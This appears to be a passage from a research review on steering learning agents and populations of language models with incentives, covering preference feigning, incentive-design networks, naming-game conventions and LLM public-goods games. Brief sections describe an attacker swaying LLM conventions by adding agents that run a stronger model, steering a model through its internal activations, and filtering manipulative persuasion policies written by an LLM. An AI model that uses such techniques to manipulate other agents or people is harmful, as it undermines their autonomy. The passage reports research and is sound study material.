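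When the list of possible rules is short, the leader can track how likely each one is, given what it has seen, and base payments on these probabilities. Huang and colleagues tested this on two simulated learners in a stag hunt, where each gets 5 if both hunt and 2 if both gather. The average learning rate was either 0.7 or 1.0, and the leader didn't know which. The table shows how often each plan brought the learners within 0.01 of the best outcome, and what it cost.

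| Leader's plan | Slow learners: success | Cost | Fast learners: success | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assume they are slow | 99% | 10.6 | 100% | 8.2 |
| Assume they are fast | 13% | 7.6 | 100% | 5.6 |
| Update probabilities | 87% | 10.5 | 99% | 6.1 |

Updating saves money when the learners are fast. When they are slow, updating costs about the same as the cautious plan and fails more often. If both speeds are equally likely, the cautious plan costs 1.1 more on average and succeeds 6.5 percentage points more often, so it is better for a leader that would lose more than about 17 by failing.

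When the list of possible learning rules is long, tracking the probability of each is impractical, so the leader first spends some rounds identifying the rule and then steers as if its best guess were correct. In one test, each of ten agents could be an ordinary learner or one of two "avaricious" types, which learn more slowly when payments exceed some level and so collect more money. There were 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible combinations. Small payments can't reveal the avaricious types, because they behave normally until payments exceed that level. Payments designed to tell the types apart identified them almost perfectly in 30 rounds, while random payments took more than 300.

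### Planning from a handful of observations

Canyakmaz, Sakos and colleagues (2024), in *Learning and steering game dynamics towards desirable outcomes*, do without a list of learning rules. Their method, SIAR-MPC, fits a model to a few observations and then uses the model to plan incentives. The leader knows the followers' payoffs and can see their current probabilities and how fast these are changing. It proceeds as follows:

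1. It makes small random changes to the incentives and records how the followers' probabilities move.
2. It fits polynomials to these movements. The polynomials must keep the probabilities valid and make followers move toward choices that pay more.
3. It uses the fitted model to find the sequence of incentives that best balances closeness to the target against the size of the incentives and how sharply they change.
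4. It applies the first incentive in the sequence, observes the result and plans again.

The constraints in step 2 make up for the lack of data. In a stag hunt, SIAR-MPC needed only four observations to steer two simulated learners to the better equilibrium. Over 100 starting points, their final probabilities of hunting were within about 0.0002 of the target on average, at a total cost of about 50. A neural network with the same constraints imposed as penalties missed by 0.66 and cost about 1,090, and a regression without the constraints missed by 0.78 and cost about 1,270.

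This stag hunt is an easy case because the learners followed the replicator equation, which is itself a polynomial. In matching pennies, Canyakmaz and colleagues used a learning rule that isn't polynomial, and the target was an equilibrium in which the learners choose at random. With 50 observations, SIAR-MPC still missed the target by about 0.10 on average, compared with 0.20 and 0.28 for the other methods. They also prove that some polynomial can approximate any smooth learning rule that meets the constraints, but they don't prove that a few observations are enough to find it.

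### When the leader doesn't know the payoffs

Yorulmaz and Başar's method, Learn-Compute-Steer, is for a leader that knows the rules of the game and its own goal but not what the followers want. The leader sees only what happens in each round.

The leader learns preferences by offering payments. Suppose that payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and that a commuter values a car trip 0.4 more than a bus trip. A payment above 0.4 makes the bus the better choice, so the leader can search for the point where the commuter switches:

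1. It starts with the range from 0 to 1 and tests the payments 0.25 and 0.75.
2. It offers each payment for a fixed number of rounds. For a commuter whose total regret over N rounds is at most √N, the first tests last 256 rounds each.
3. If the commuter takes the bus at least three-quarters of the time, the payment was roughly large enough. If the commuter takes it at most a quarter of the time, the payment was roughly too small. Anything in between is inconclusive.
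4. The leader narrows the range and runs longer tests within it.

At a payment of 0.75, the commuter loses 0.35 on every car trip. A regret of at most 16 allows no more than 45 such trips in 256 rounds, so the leader gets a clear result and can rule out any value above 0.83. The payment of 0.25 may give no clear result because it is close to the true value of 0.4. But the true value can't be close to both payments, so at least one test is always conclusive, and the range shrinks by at least a sixth. Halving the final error takes about four times as many rounds, and Yorulmaz and Başar show that no method can do much better.

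With several followers, one follower's preferences may depend on what the others do, so the leader tests one at a time and pays the others 2 each to stick to a particular action. It must repeat this for every combination of actions, and ten followers with two actions each have 1,024 combinations. In games with several stages, it must also pay followers to stick to a plan at every decision they reach other than the one it is testing. Decisions that rarely arise are slow to test. The bound on the number of rounds is 10,000 times as high for a decision that comes up 1% of the time as for one that always comes up.

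To compute its target, the leader looks for the recommendations that serve it best among those no follower would gain by disobeying. It runs two algorithms against each other. One adjusts the recommendations to benefit the leader, while the other looks for the disobedience that would benefit a follower most. To steer, the leader recommends the average of the results so far and makes the same kind of payments as in the path-of-play method.

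The leader does all this at once, using about t^(3/4) of the first t rounds for tests. That is a tenth of the first 10,000 rounds but a hundredth of the first 100 million, so test payments, averaged over all rounds, shrink to zero. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the leader's shortfall from its best equilibrium shrinks at the same T^(−1/4) rate as the directness gap, while average payments shrink more slowly. The published payment charts cover only the steering rounds and leave out what the leader spent on learning.

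The guarantee relies on followers learning separately in each context, with each test as one context and the steering rounds as another. A commuter who has just spent 256 rounds earning 0.75 per bus trip must start the next test as if those rounds had never happened. Someone who kept taking the bus out of habit would appear to like it more than they do. A program could keep separate records for each context, but people are less likely to. Yorulmaz and Başar suggest relaxing this assumption in future work.

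### Followers who feign their preferences

All these methods also assume that followers don't choose their behaviour to change the leader's future incentives. A commuter who wanted to appear to hate the bus could refuse it throughout a test at 0.75, but would give up 0.35 × 256, or about 90, far more than the allowed regret of 16. The no-regret assumption therefore rules out such pretence in a test, but a follower who cares about what happens afterwards might still accept the loss.

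Yu and Chen (2024), in *Decentralized Online Learning in General-Sum Stackelberg Games*, show how a follower can profit from misleading a leader that learns. In their example, the leader chooses a row, the follower sees it and then chooses a column. Each cell gives the leader's payoff and then the follower's:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.3, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.05 |
| Bottom | 0.2, 1 | 0.3, 0.1 |

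An honest follower always chooses Left. The leader learns that it gets 0.3 from Top and 0.2 from Bottom, so it settles on Top and the follower gets 0.1. But if the follower answers Top with Right, the leader gets only 0.1 from Top, so it switches to Bottom and the follower gets 1.

This deception loses the follower 0.05 each time the leader tries Top, but a leader that learns well soon stops trying it, so the follower's average regret shrinks to zero. Assuming that followers have no regret overall therefore doesn't rule out manipulation. The deception would show up in the follower's regret over only the rounds in which the leader chose Top, because the follower keeps making the worse choice in those rounds.

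To find the best deception, the follower checks the possible outcomes in order of its own preference. For each, it asks whether the leader would take the action needed for that outcome if the follower met every other action with the response worst for the leader. It picks the first outcome that passes. To do this, the follower must know the leader's payoffs or be able to observe them. Yu and Chen argue that a follower who sees only its own payoffs can do no better than respond honestly. In a randomly generated game with five actions for each player, manipulation raised the follower's average payoff by about 0.22 when it knew the leader's payoffs and by about 0.3 when it had to learn them from noisy observations.

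The rule that adds excess use to the toll is easy to manipulate if each person has their own toll. Suppose a heavy user has settled at their target of 1 unit with a toll of 1.5, for a net benefit of 0.5 per round. If this person stays off the road for three rounds, they give up 1.5 in total, but the toll drops by 1 each round and becomes a subsidy of 1.5. If they then return to using exactly 1 unit, the leader has no reason to change the subsidy, and their net benefit is 3.5 in every later round. A toll shared by thousands of drivers avoids this problem because one driver hardly affects the group's average. So does a toll equal to the harm a driver does to others, which in the toll game depends on how much other people drive.

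### How much feigning costs

A leader can save money with personalized incentives by paying only those who need persuading, but this gives people a reason to seem reluctant. Araldo, Mayer and colleagues (2026) cite evidence in *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* that some people worked less to qualify for a subsidy meant for the underemployed. They argue that earlier theory exaggerated the danger because it assumed followers could simply report false preferences. If the leader judges people by their choices, a person who wants to seem reluctant has to make the choices a reluctant person would make.

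Suppose a keen cyclist values a bike trip 1.1 more than a car trip and cycles 75% of the time. Reluctant cyclists do so 25% of the time, and the city pays them 1 per bike trip. A 1-unit subsidy would raise the keen cyclist's share of bike trips to 89% and a reluctant one's to 48%. (These shares follow from the standard logit model of choice, which Araldo and colleagues use.)

| Keen cyclist's behaviour | Average benefit per trip, relative to always driving |
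|---|---|
| Honest, no subsidy | 0.82 |
| Says they are reluctant, gets the subsidy and cycles as they like | 1.87 |
| Acts reluctant, no subsidy yet | 0.27 |
| Acts reluctant, gets the subsidy | 1.00 |

The cyclist would gain 1.05 per trip by making a false statement, but gains only about 0.17 per trip by acting as if it were true, and only after the city starts paying. Until then, the cyclist loses 0.55 per trip by acting this way. If the city takes ten trips to reach the wrong conclusion, the cyclist needs about 32 more to recover the loss.

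Araldo and colleagues prove an upper limit on what a person can gain in round t from the change in incentives:

gain ≤ R√((t − 1)D/2)

R is the difference between the pretender's average benefit with the highest incentive and with the lowest. D measures how easily the leader can distinguish the two types by observing one choice. If the types are hard to distinguish, pretending has little effect on what the leader believes, so a leader that learns slowly is harder to manipulate but also takes longer to give each person the right incentive.

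A follower can't gain by pretending in any round where this limit is below what it loses by acting against its own preferences. In the cycling example, however, this guarantee covers only the first three trips, and the city may already be deceived by the later ones.

In simulations based on London travel choices, travellers did better by behaving honestly when the regulator learned from their choices, but better by pretending when the regulator believed what they said. The incentives were £0, £0.10 and £0.90 per trip, so there was little to gain. The printed preference values also put the three types in the opposite order to the one the theory requires, which makes the simulation hard to check.

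The people in this model pick one type and imitate it in every round. Araldo and colleagues exclude more complicated plans because people have limited time and attention. But a cyclist who had acted reluctant for many rounds could then cycle whenever they liked and keep collecting the subsidy until the city revised its estimate of their preferences.

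## Can populations of AI agents be steered?

Some AI agents learn by trial and error to collect a numerical reward, so a leader can change their behaviour by changing the reward. Others are language models, which take a description of their situation as input and reply in text. A language model may give the same reply even when the description states that the payoffs have changed.

### Networks that design incentives

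In *Coordinating the Crowd* (2019), Mguni and co-authors let simulated agents learn under one set of incentives, measured the outcome, and searched for a better set. In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020), Yang and co-authors trained agents to reward one another, taking into account how each reward would change what the recipient learned. Both methods had to start again for each new game.

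Thoma, Piliouras and Marris (2026), in *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks*, train one network to design incentives for a whole class of games:

1. The network reads a game and proposes payments or taxes.
2. A second network, which they trained beforehand, predicts the equilibrium of the changed game.
3. The program scores that equilibrium against the leader's goal.
4. It works backward through both networks to find how to improve the first one, then moves on to other games.

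The last step needs an equilibrium that changes smoothly with the payments, but Nash equilibria can suddenly appear or vanish as payments change. Thoma and colleagues therefore use correlated equilibria, in which a shared signal can link the followers' choices, and select the one that spreads probability most evenly over the outcomes. This selects a single equilibrium for each game, but followers may not play it. In a two-person adoption game, the selected equilibrium has both people adopting about 43% of the time, neither adopting 28% of the time, and only one adopting 29% of the time. Real people would probably settle on both adopting or neither adopting.

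They tested the method on randomly generated two-player games with up to 16 actions per player. In the contract task, an employer pays workers according to results because it can't see their effort. In the scheduling task, taxes spread jobs across machines so that the busiest one finishes sooner. In the third task, the network designs a game whose equilibrium matches a given target.

| Task | Score at the predicted equilibrium | Score at the exact equilibrium | Baseline |
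|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts: employer's gain | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0 (no contract) |
| Scheduling: change in finishing time | −0.34 | −0.10 | 0 (no taxes) |
| Matching a target: distance from it | 0.056 | 0.175 | 0.400 (all outcomes equally likely) |

Most of the gain in the first two tasks disappears when an exact solver replaces the second network. At the exact equilibrium, 48% of the contracts left the employer worse off than with no contract. Thoma and colleagues suspect that the first network learned to exploit the second one's errors, and suggest continuing to train the second on the games the first produces. The baselines are also weak, since none is a rival design method.

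In *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems*, Wei, Han and Fu (2026) study followers that don't affect one another but whose combined behaviour matters to the leader. Their algorithm adjusts the payments and the followers' plans together in small steps, while requiring each follower's plan to earn at least as much as any alternative. If a follower has several equally good plans, the algorithm picks the one that suits the leader best, so the leader is optimistic.

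The algorithm can stop at a poor solution. In one of the paper's examples, the leader can redirect one follower for a payment of 1 and another for a payment of 2. Redirecting either is worth 5 to the leader, and redirecting both is worth 6, so the leader does best by paying only the first, for a net gain of 4. But if the leader is paying nobody, a slightly higher payment to either follower costs money without changing what the follower does, so a method that adjusts payments in small steps may never move away from paying nothing.

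The same problem appeared in a simulation with two robots on a six-by-six grid. Each robot earned 10 at its main goal and 8 at a lesser one, and the leader wanted both to go to lesser goals. The algorithm gave the leader 0.07, 1.75 and 8.94 from three different sets of starting plans. The best result came from plans that already suited the leader. Wei and colleagues didn't compare the algorithm with any other method.

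### Conventions among language models

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, had language models play the naming game, which Centola and colleagues used in their tipping experiment with people. Agents are paired at random and gain by picking the same name from a short list. Nobody asks them to reach general agreement, but the whole population comes to use one name.

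Ashery and colleagues found that some names won more often than others even when individual agents had no initial preference, which they call collective bias. *Unmasking conversational bias in AI multiagent systems* adds that a population can agree on a name that its members are unlikely to choose on their own. A leader therefore can't predict the convention by testing one agent alone. Ashery and colleagues also found that small committed minorities could overturn an established convention.

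Critics objected that the models might be reproducing their training data, and that it was trivial for an agent to repeat a name that had just worked. Ashery and colleagues answer in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that this rule is a standard part of the naming game, and that the objection overlooks the collective results. The reply doesn't settle whether training data contributed. If it did, the results might change in a less familiar game.

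Later tests with more models confirm that a committed minority can overturn a convention, but the share needed varies by model. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) covers twelve models. In one run, six committed agents took 162 interactions, or about 13 or 14 per agent, to overturn a convention that all 24 agents had held. The researchers could estimate a critical mass for only seven of the models, and none of the estimates fell in the human range of 21% to 25%, so a leader would have to measure the threshold for the model it wants to steer.

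The leader may also have to act early. All the models that reached agreement did so faster than the classical naming game, which takes a median of 2,076 interactions, and the quickest was 28 times as fast. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) describes the classical game, in which a speaker says a name from its own list. If the listener knows the name, both forget all their other names. Otherwise, the listener adds it to its own list.

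*Indirect tipping* (2026) measures the critical mass for each pair of names in populations of 100 to 10,000 agents. As the population grows, chance matters less and the critical mass approaches the mean-field prediction. This would help a leader plan for a large population, but simulations at that scale may not use live models. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026), for instance, replaces each agent with choice probabilities that researchers had extracted from four models, because querying a model at every interaction would cost too much. These probabilities can't show how a live model would react to situations that weren't recorded.

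A leader, or an attacker, might gain influence without committed agents by adding agents that run on a stronger model. In *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026), the stronger model's convention takes over in populations that mix models from seven families. The proposed explanation is that language models repeat whatever name is most common in their memory, and larger models do so more firmly.

### Calculating an equilibrium for language models

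A language model can write almost anything, so listing its possible strategies is hopeless. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Active Alignment*, simplify the problem by having each model choose how much weight to give the views of different human groups. They imagine models that run social media accounts, each with the payoff

β₁ × attention − β₂ × inconsistency − β₃ × overlap with the other models

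Attention is higher for larger groups, and inconsistency is higher when a model mixes groups that answer questions differently. The platform influences the three β values through its ranking and recommendation rules.

Wang and colleagues prove that at most one equilibrium has every model giving some weight to every group. In that equilibrium, except for a few special β values, all the models choose the same weights:

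w = (2β₂C + (M − 1)β₃I)⁻¹(β₁a − λ1)

Here, a is the list of the groups' shares of the population, C measures the inconsistency between groups, M is the number of models, I is the identity matrix, 1 is a list of ones, and λ makes the weights add up to 1.

Suppose there are three models and two groups, one with 70% of the population and the other with 30%. With two groups, the inconsistency penalty is the same for every mix, so it doesn't affect the result. If β₁ and β₃ are equal, each model gives the large group a weight of 60% and the small group 40%. If β₁ is five times β₃, the small group's weight falls to zero. The platform can raise it again by penalising overlap more heavily.

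But the formula doesn't cover every equilibrium. When β₁ and β₃ are equal, there is also an equilibrium in which two models serve only the large group and the third serves only the small one. If the models adjusted separately in small steps, almost any disturbance would move them from the 60–40 split to this specialised pattern. Wang and colleagues focus on equilibria in which every model serves every group because they regard the others as cases of exclusion, but in this example both groups are still served. A platform that relied on the formula could predict the wrong behaviour.

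They applied the formula to small models that they or others had trained on different groups' data, and counted a group as excluded if its weight fell below 5%. For groups defined by personality traits, exclusion occurred in 5.0% of the reward settings with a reasoning version of Qwen3-4B and 1.1% with the ordinary version. Both figures leave out settings where the formula gives no valid equilibrium. Even the largest group could be excluded if its answers were too inconsistent with the others'. These equilibria were calculated, and no language model chose a group in response to a reward.

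### Limiting a persuasive leader

The leader can be a language model. In de Curtò and de Zarzà (2026), *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance*, Llama-3.3-70B writes policies for persuading 80 networked agents to cooperate. It proposes one every ten steps, and the program adds alternatives, many of them designed to break the rules of a governance layer. This layer rejects policies that use fear, exaggeration or misleading claims, or that are too intense. It then chooses among the rest by weighing cooperation against manipulation, and weakens the chosen policy's effect.

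| | Cooperation | Autonomy | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 0.873 | 0.867 | 0.645 |
| Bans only, then the most intense policy left | 0.802 | 0.960 | 0.733 |
| Full governance | 0.770 | 0.985 | 0.741 |

Cooperation started at about 0.65 with no limits, with bans alone and with full governance. The bans lower cooperation by 7 percentage points and raise autonomy by 9. The remaining controls lower cooperation by another 3 points and raise autonomy by another 2.5. The combined score is the product of cooperation, autonomy and measures of honesty and fairness. Full governance scores only 0.008 higher than the bans alone, a difference much smaller than the score's variation from step to step. The ranking also depends on the formula, since having no limits would score highest if cooperation entered the product three times instead of once.

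The 80 agents are formulas, not language models. More exposure to persuasion makes an agent more likely to cooperate, and the program calculates autonomy by subtracting a multiple of average exposure, adjusted for susceptibility. The conflict between cooperation and autonomy is therefore an assumption of the simulation. The experiment shows how governance rules change the balance between the two, but not how large the trade-off would be for real people or AI agents.

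### Several advisers at once

The cases so far have had one leader. *Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) considers several AI advisers, each telling its own clients what to do to maximise the clients' total payoff. Clients meet at random and always obey. If each adviser serves only one role in the game, such as buyers but not sellers, the outcomes are the ordinary equilibria. New outcomes can arise when an adviser serves both sides of an interaction.

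In one prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get −2 each and two defectors get −4 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −5. Suppose one adviser has 90% of the clients in each role and another has the other 10%. The large adviser's clients mostly meet one another, so it does best by telling them all to cooperate, and they average −2.3. The small adviser tells its clients to defect, and they average −0.4.

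Most people now cooperate without payment, but only because they obey their adviser. If one of the large adviser's clients defected, that client would also average −0.4. Clients who could switch advisers would have the same reason to leave. If the large adviser's share fell below half, it would no longer gain by telling all its clients to cooperate.

Having more clients can help or hurt. In a game that rewards the majority choice, the larger adviser's clients do better. In another example, ten players each pick a number from 1 to 100, and those whose number was picked by exactly four players share a prize of 100. One adviser directs five of the players, another directs four and a third directs one. The adviser with four gives them all the same number, while the adviser with five gives four of them the same number and has to give the fifth a different one. The adviser with one player earns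 nothing, and the other two usually split the prize, with average totals of 49.99 for the five players and 49.00 for the four. That is 9.998 per client for the adviser with five and 12.25 for the adviser with four.

If the game repeats and the advisers are patient enough, almost any outcome can be sustained as a near-equilibrium, provided each adviser gets more than the minimum the others could force on it. The main difficulty is that advisers can see that too many people defected, but not who advised them. In the proof, the advisers take turns making secret, random test moves. If behaviour changes by more than the adviser under review could have caused, someone else must have deviated, and the review moves on. If the adviser under review deviates too often, the others punish it for a set period.

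Patient advisers can therefore sustain bad outcomes as well as good ones, so the problem of choosing an equilibrium arises again among the leaders. All these results are theoretical. Shaki and colleagues cite evidence that people often follow AI advice, but that is much weaker than always following it, especially when they would gain by disobeying.

### Do language models respond to incentives?

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*. Six players start with 40 units each, and in each of ten rounds a player can contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a common fund. If the fund ends below 120 units, there is a probability p that the players lose everything they have kept. The group does best by contributing nothing when p is below 50%, and by reaching the target exactly when p is above 50%, for example with 20 units from each player. Contributing nothing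 is still an equilibrium when p is above 50%.

Each group had six copies of one model. The table shows the average contribution per player, first with the standard prompt and no risk, then with a prompt saying that only the player's own payoff mattered.

| Model | Standard prompt, p = 0 | Own payoff only, p = 0 | Own payoff only, p = 10% | Own payoff only, p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the group | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
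| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

For a leader, raising the risk p is like raising a penalty. Only GPT-5.6 Luna moved from a low contribution to the fair share as the risk rose from 10% to 90%, and only with the second prompt. Strong risk aversion could explain contributing 20 to avoid a 10% risk, but it could not explain contributing when there is no risk. Several models also correctly identified which strategy had the higher average payoff at each risk level, yet contributed the same amount regardless.

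The models did no better with scripted partners. They played optimally in only 186 of 1,000 games, and in all of those the best response was the fair share, which they tended to contribute anyway. Ten rounds are too few to tell whether the models would achieve no-regret learning over a longer period. Huynh and colleagues tested a single game and chose one model from each provider that could plausibly be used to run many agents. Models with stronger reasoning might respond differently.

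The wording of a game can affect how language models play more than its payoffs do. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had four older Llama and Qwen models play the prisoner's dilemma for 50 rounds. The three larger models always cooperated when asked for an immediate answer. Changing the scale of the payoffs made almost no difference, but renaming the actions from "Cooperate" and "Defect" to "Circle" and "Square" reduced cooperation to between 36% and 52%. In 48 random games with neutral labels, the best of the four models came close to an equilibrium 42% of the time, and the worst never did.

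They also steered the smallest model, Llama-3-8B, by fixing one component of its internal activity at different values, which moved its probability of cooperating from 0% to 92.5%. This gives a leader with access to a model's internals a way to control it directly, without incentives, though the researchers demonstrated it in only one model.

Language models can play the equilibrium when their instructions point them toward it. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had Gemini agents bid for shares of a resource. Agents told to maximise profit in the current round converged to the Nash equilibrium. For two bidders who each value the whole resource at 2, this means each bids 0.5 and earns 0.5. When the prompt covered ten rounds and explained that all the bidders would gain from lower bids, the agents cut their bids. If both bid 0.1, each earns 0.9,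 but the seller's income falls from 1 to 0.2. The prompt recommended this strategy, so the experiment shows that the agents can follow a hint to cooperate, but not that they would think of it themselves. Groups of more than two agents didn't reach the cooperative outcome when they could see only the total of the bids.

A leader that has steered copies of one model can still fail when other models join. In Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's experiment, pairing a larger model with Llama-3-8B, which usually defected, led both to defect. In Huynh and colleagues' game, groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target. When a Qwen agent replaced one of them, the group reached it in only 11 of 30 games, because the Qwen agent usually stopped contributing in the last round. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) for testing AI systems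 among others that adapt to them, since good performance in that setting depends on everyone's responses.

Choosing which models to keep is another way to steer a population, but it can backfire. Huynh and colleagues calculated that if agents in a group of six copied whichever models earned more, the model that contributed least would spread, because it keeps more than the others in any group. At a risk of 90%, groups chosen this way would reach the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% if the model were picked at random. In a population of 30 with randomly mixed groups, the same rule would favour Gemini, which contributes exactly its fair share.
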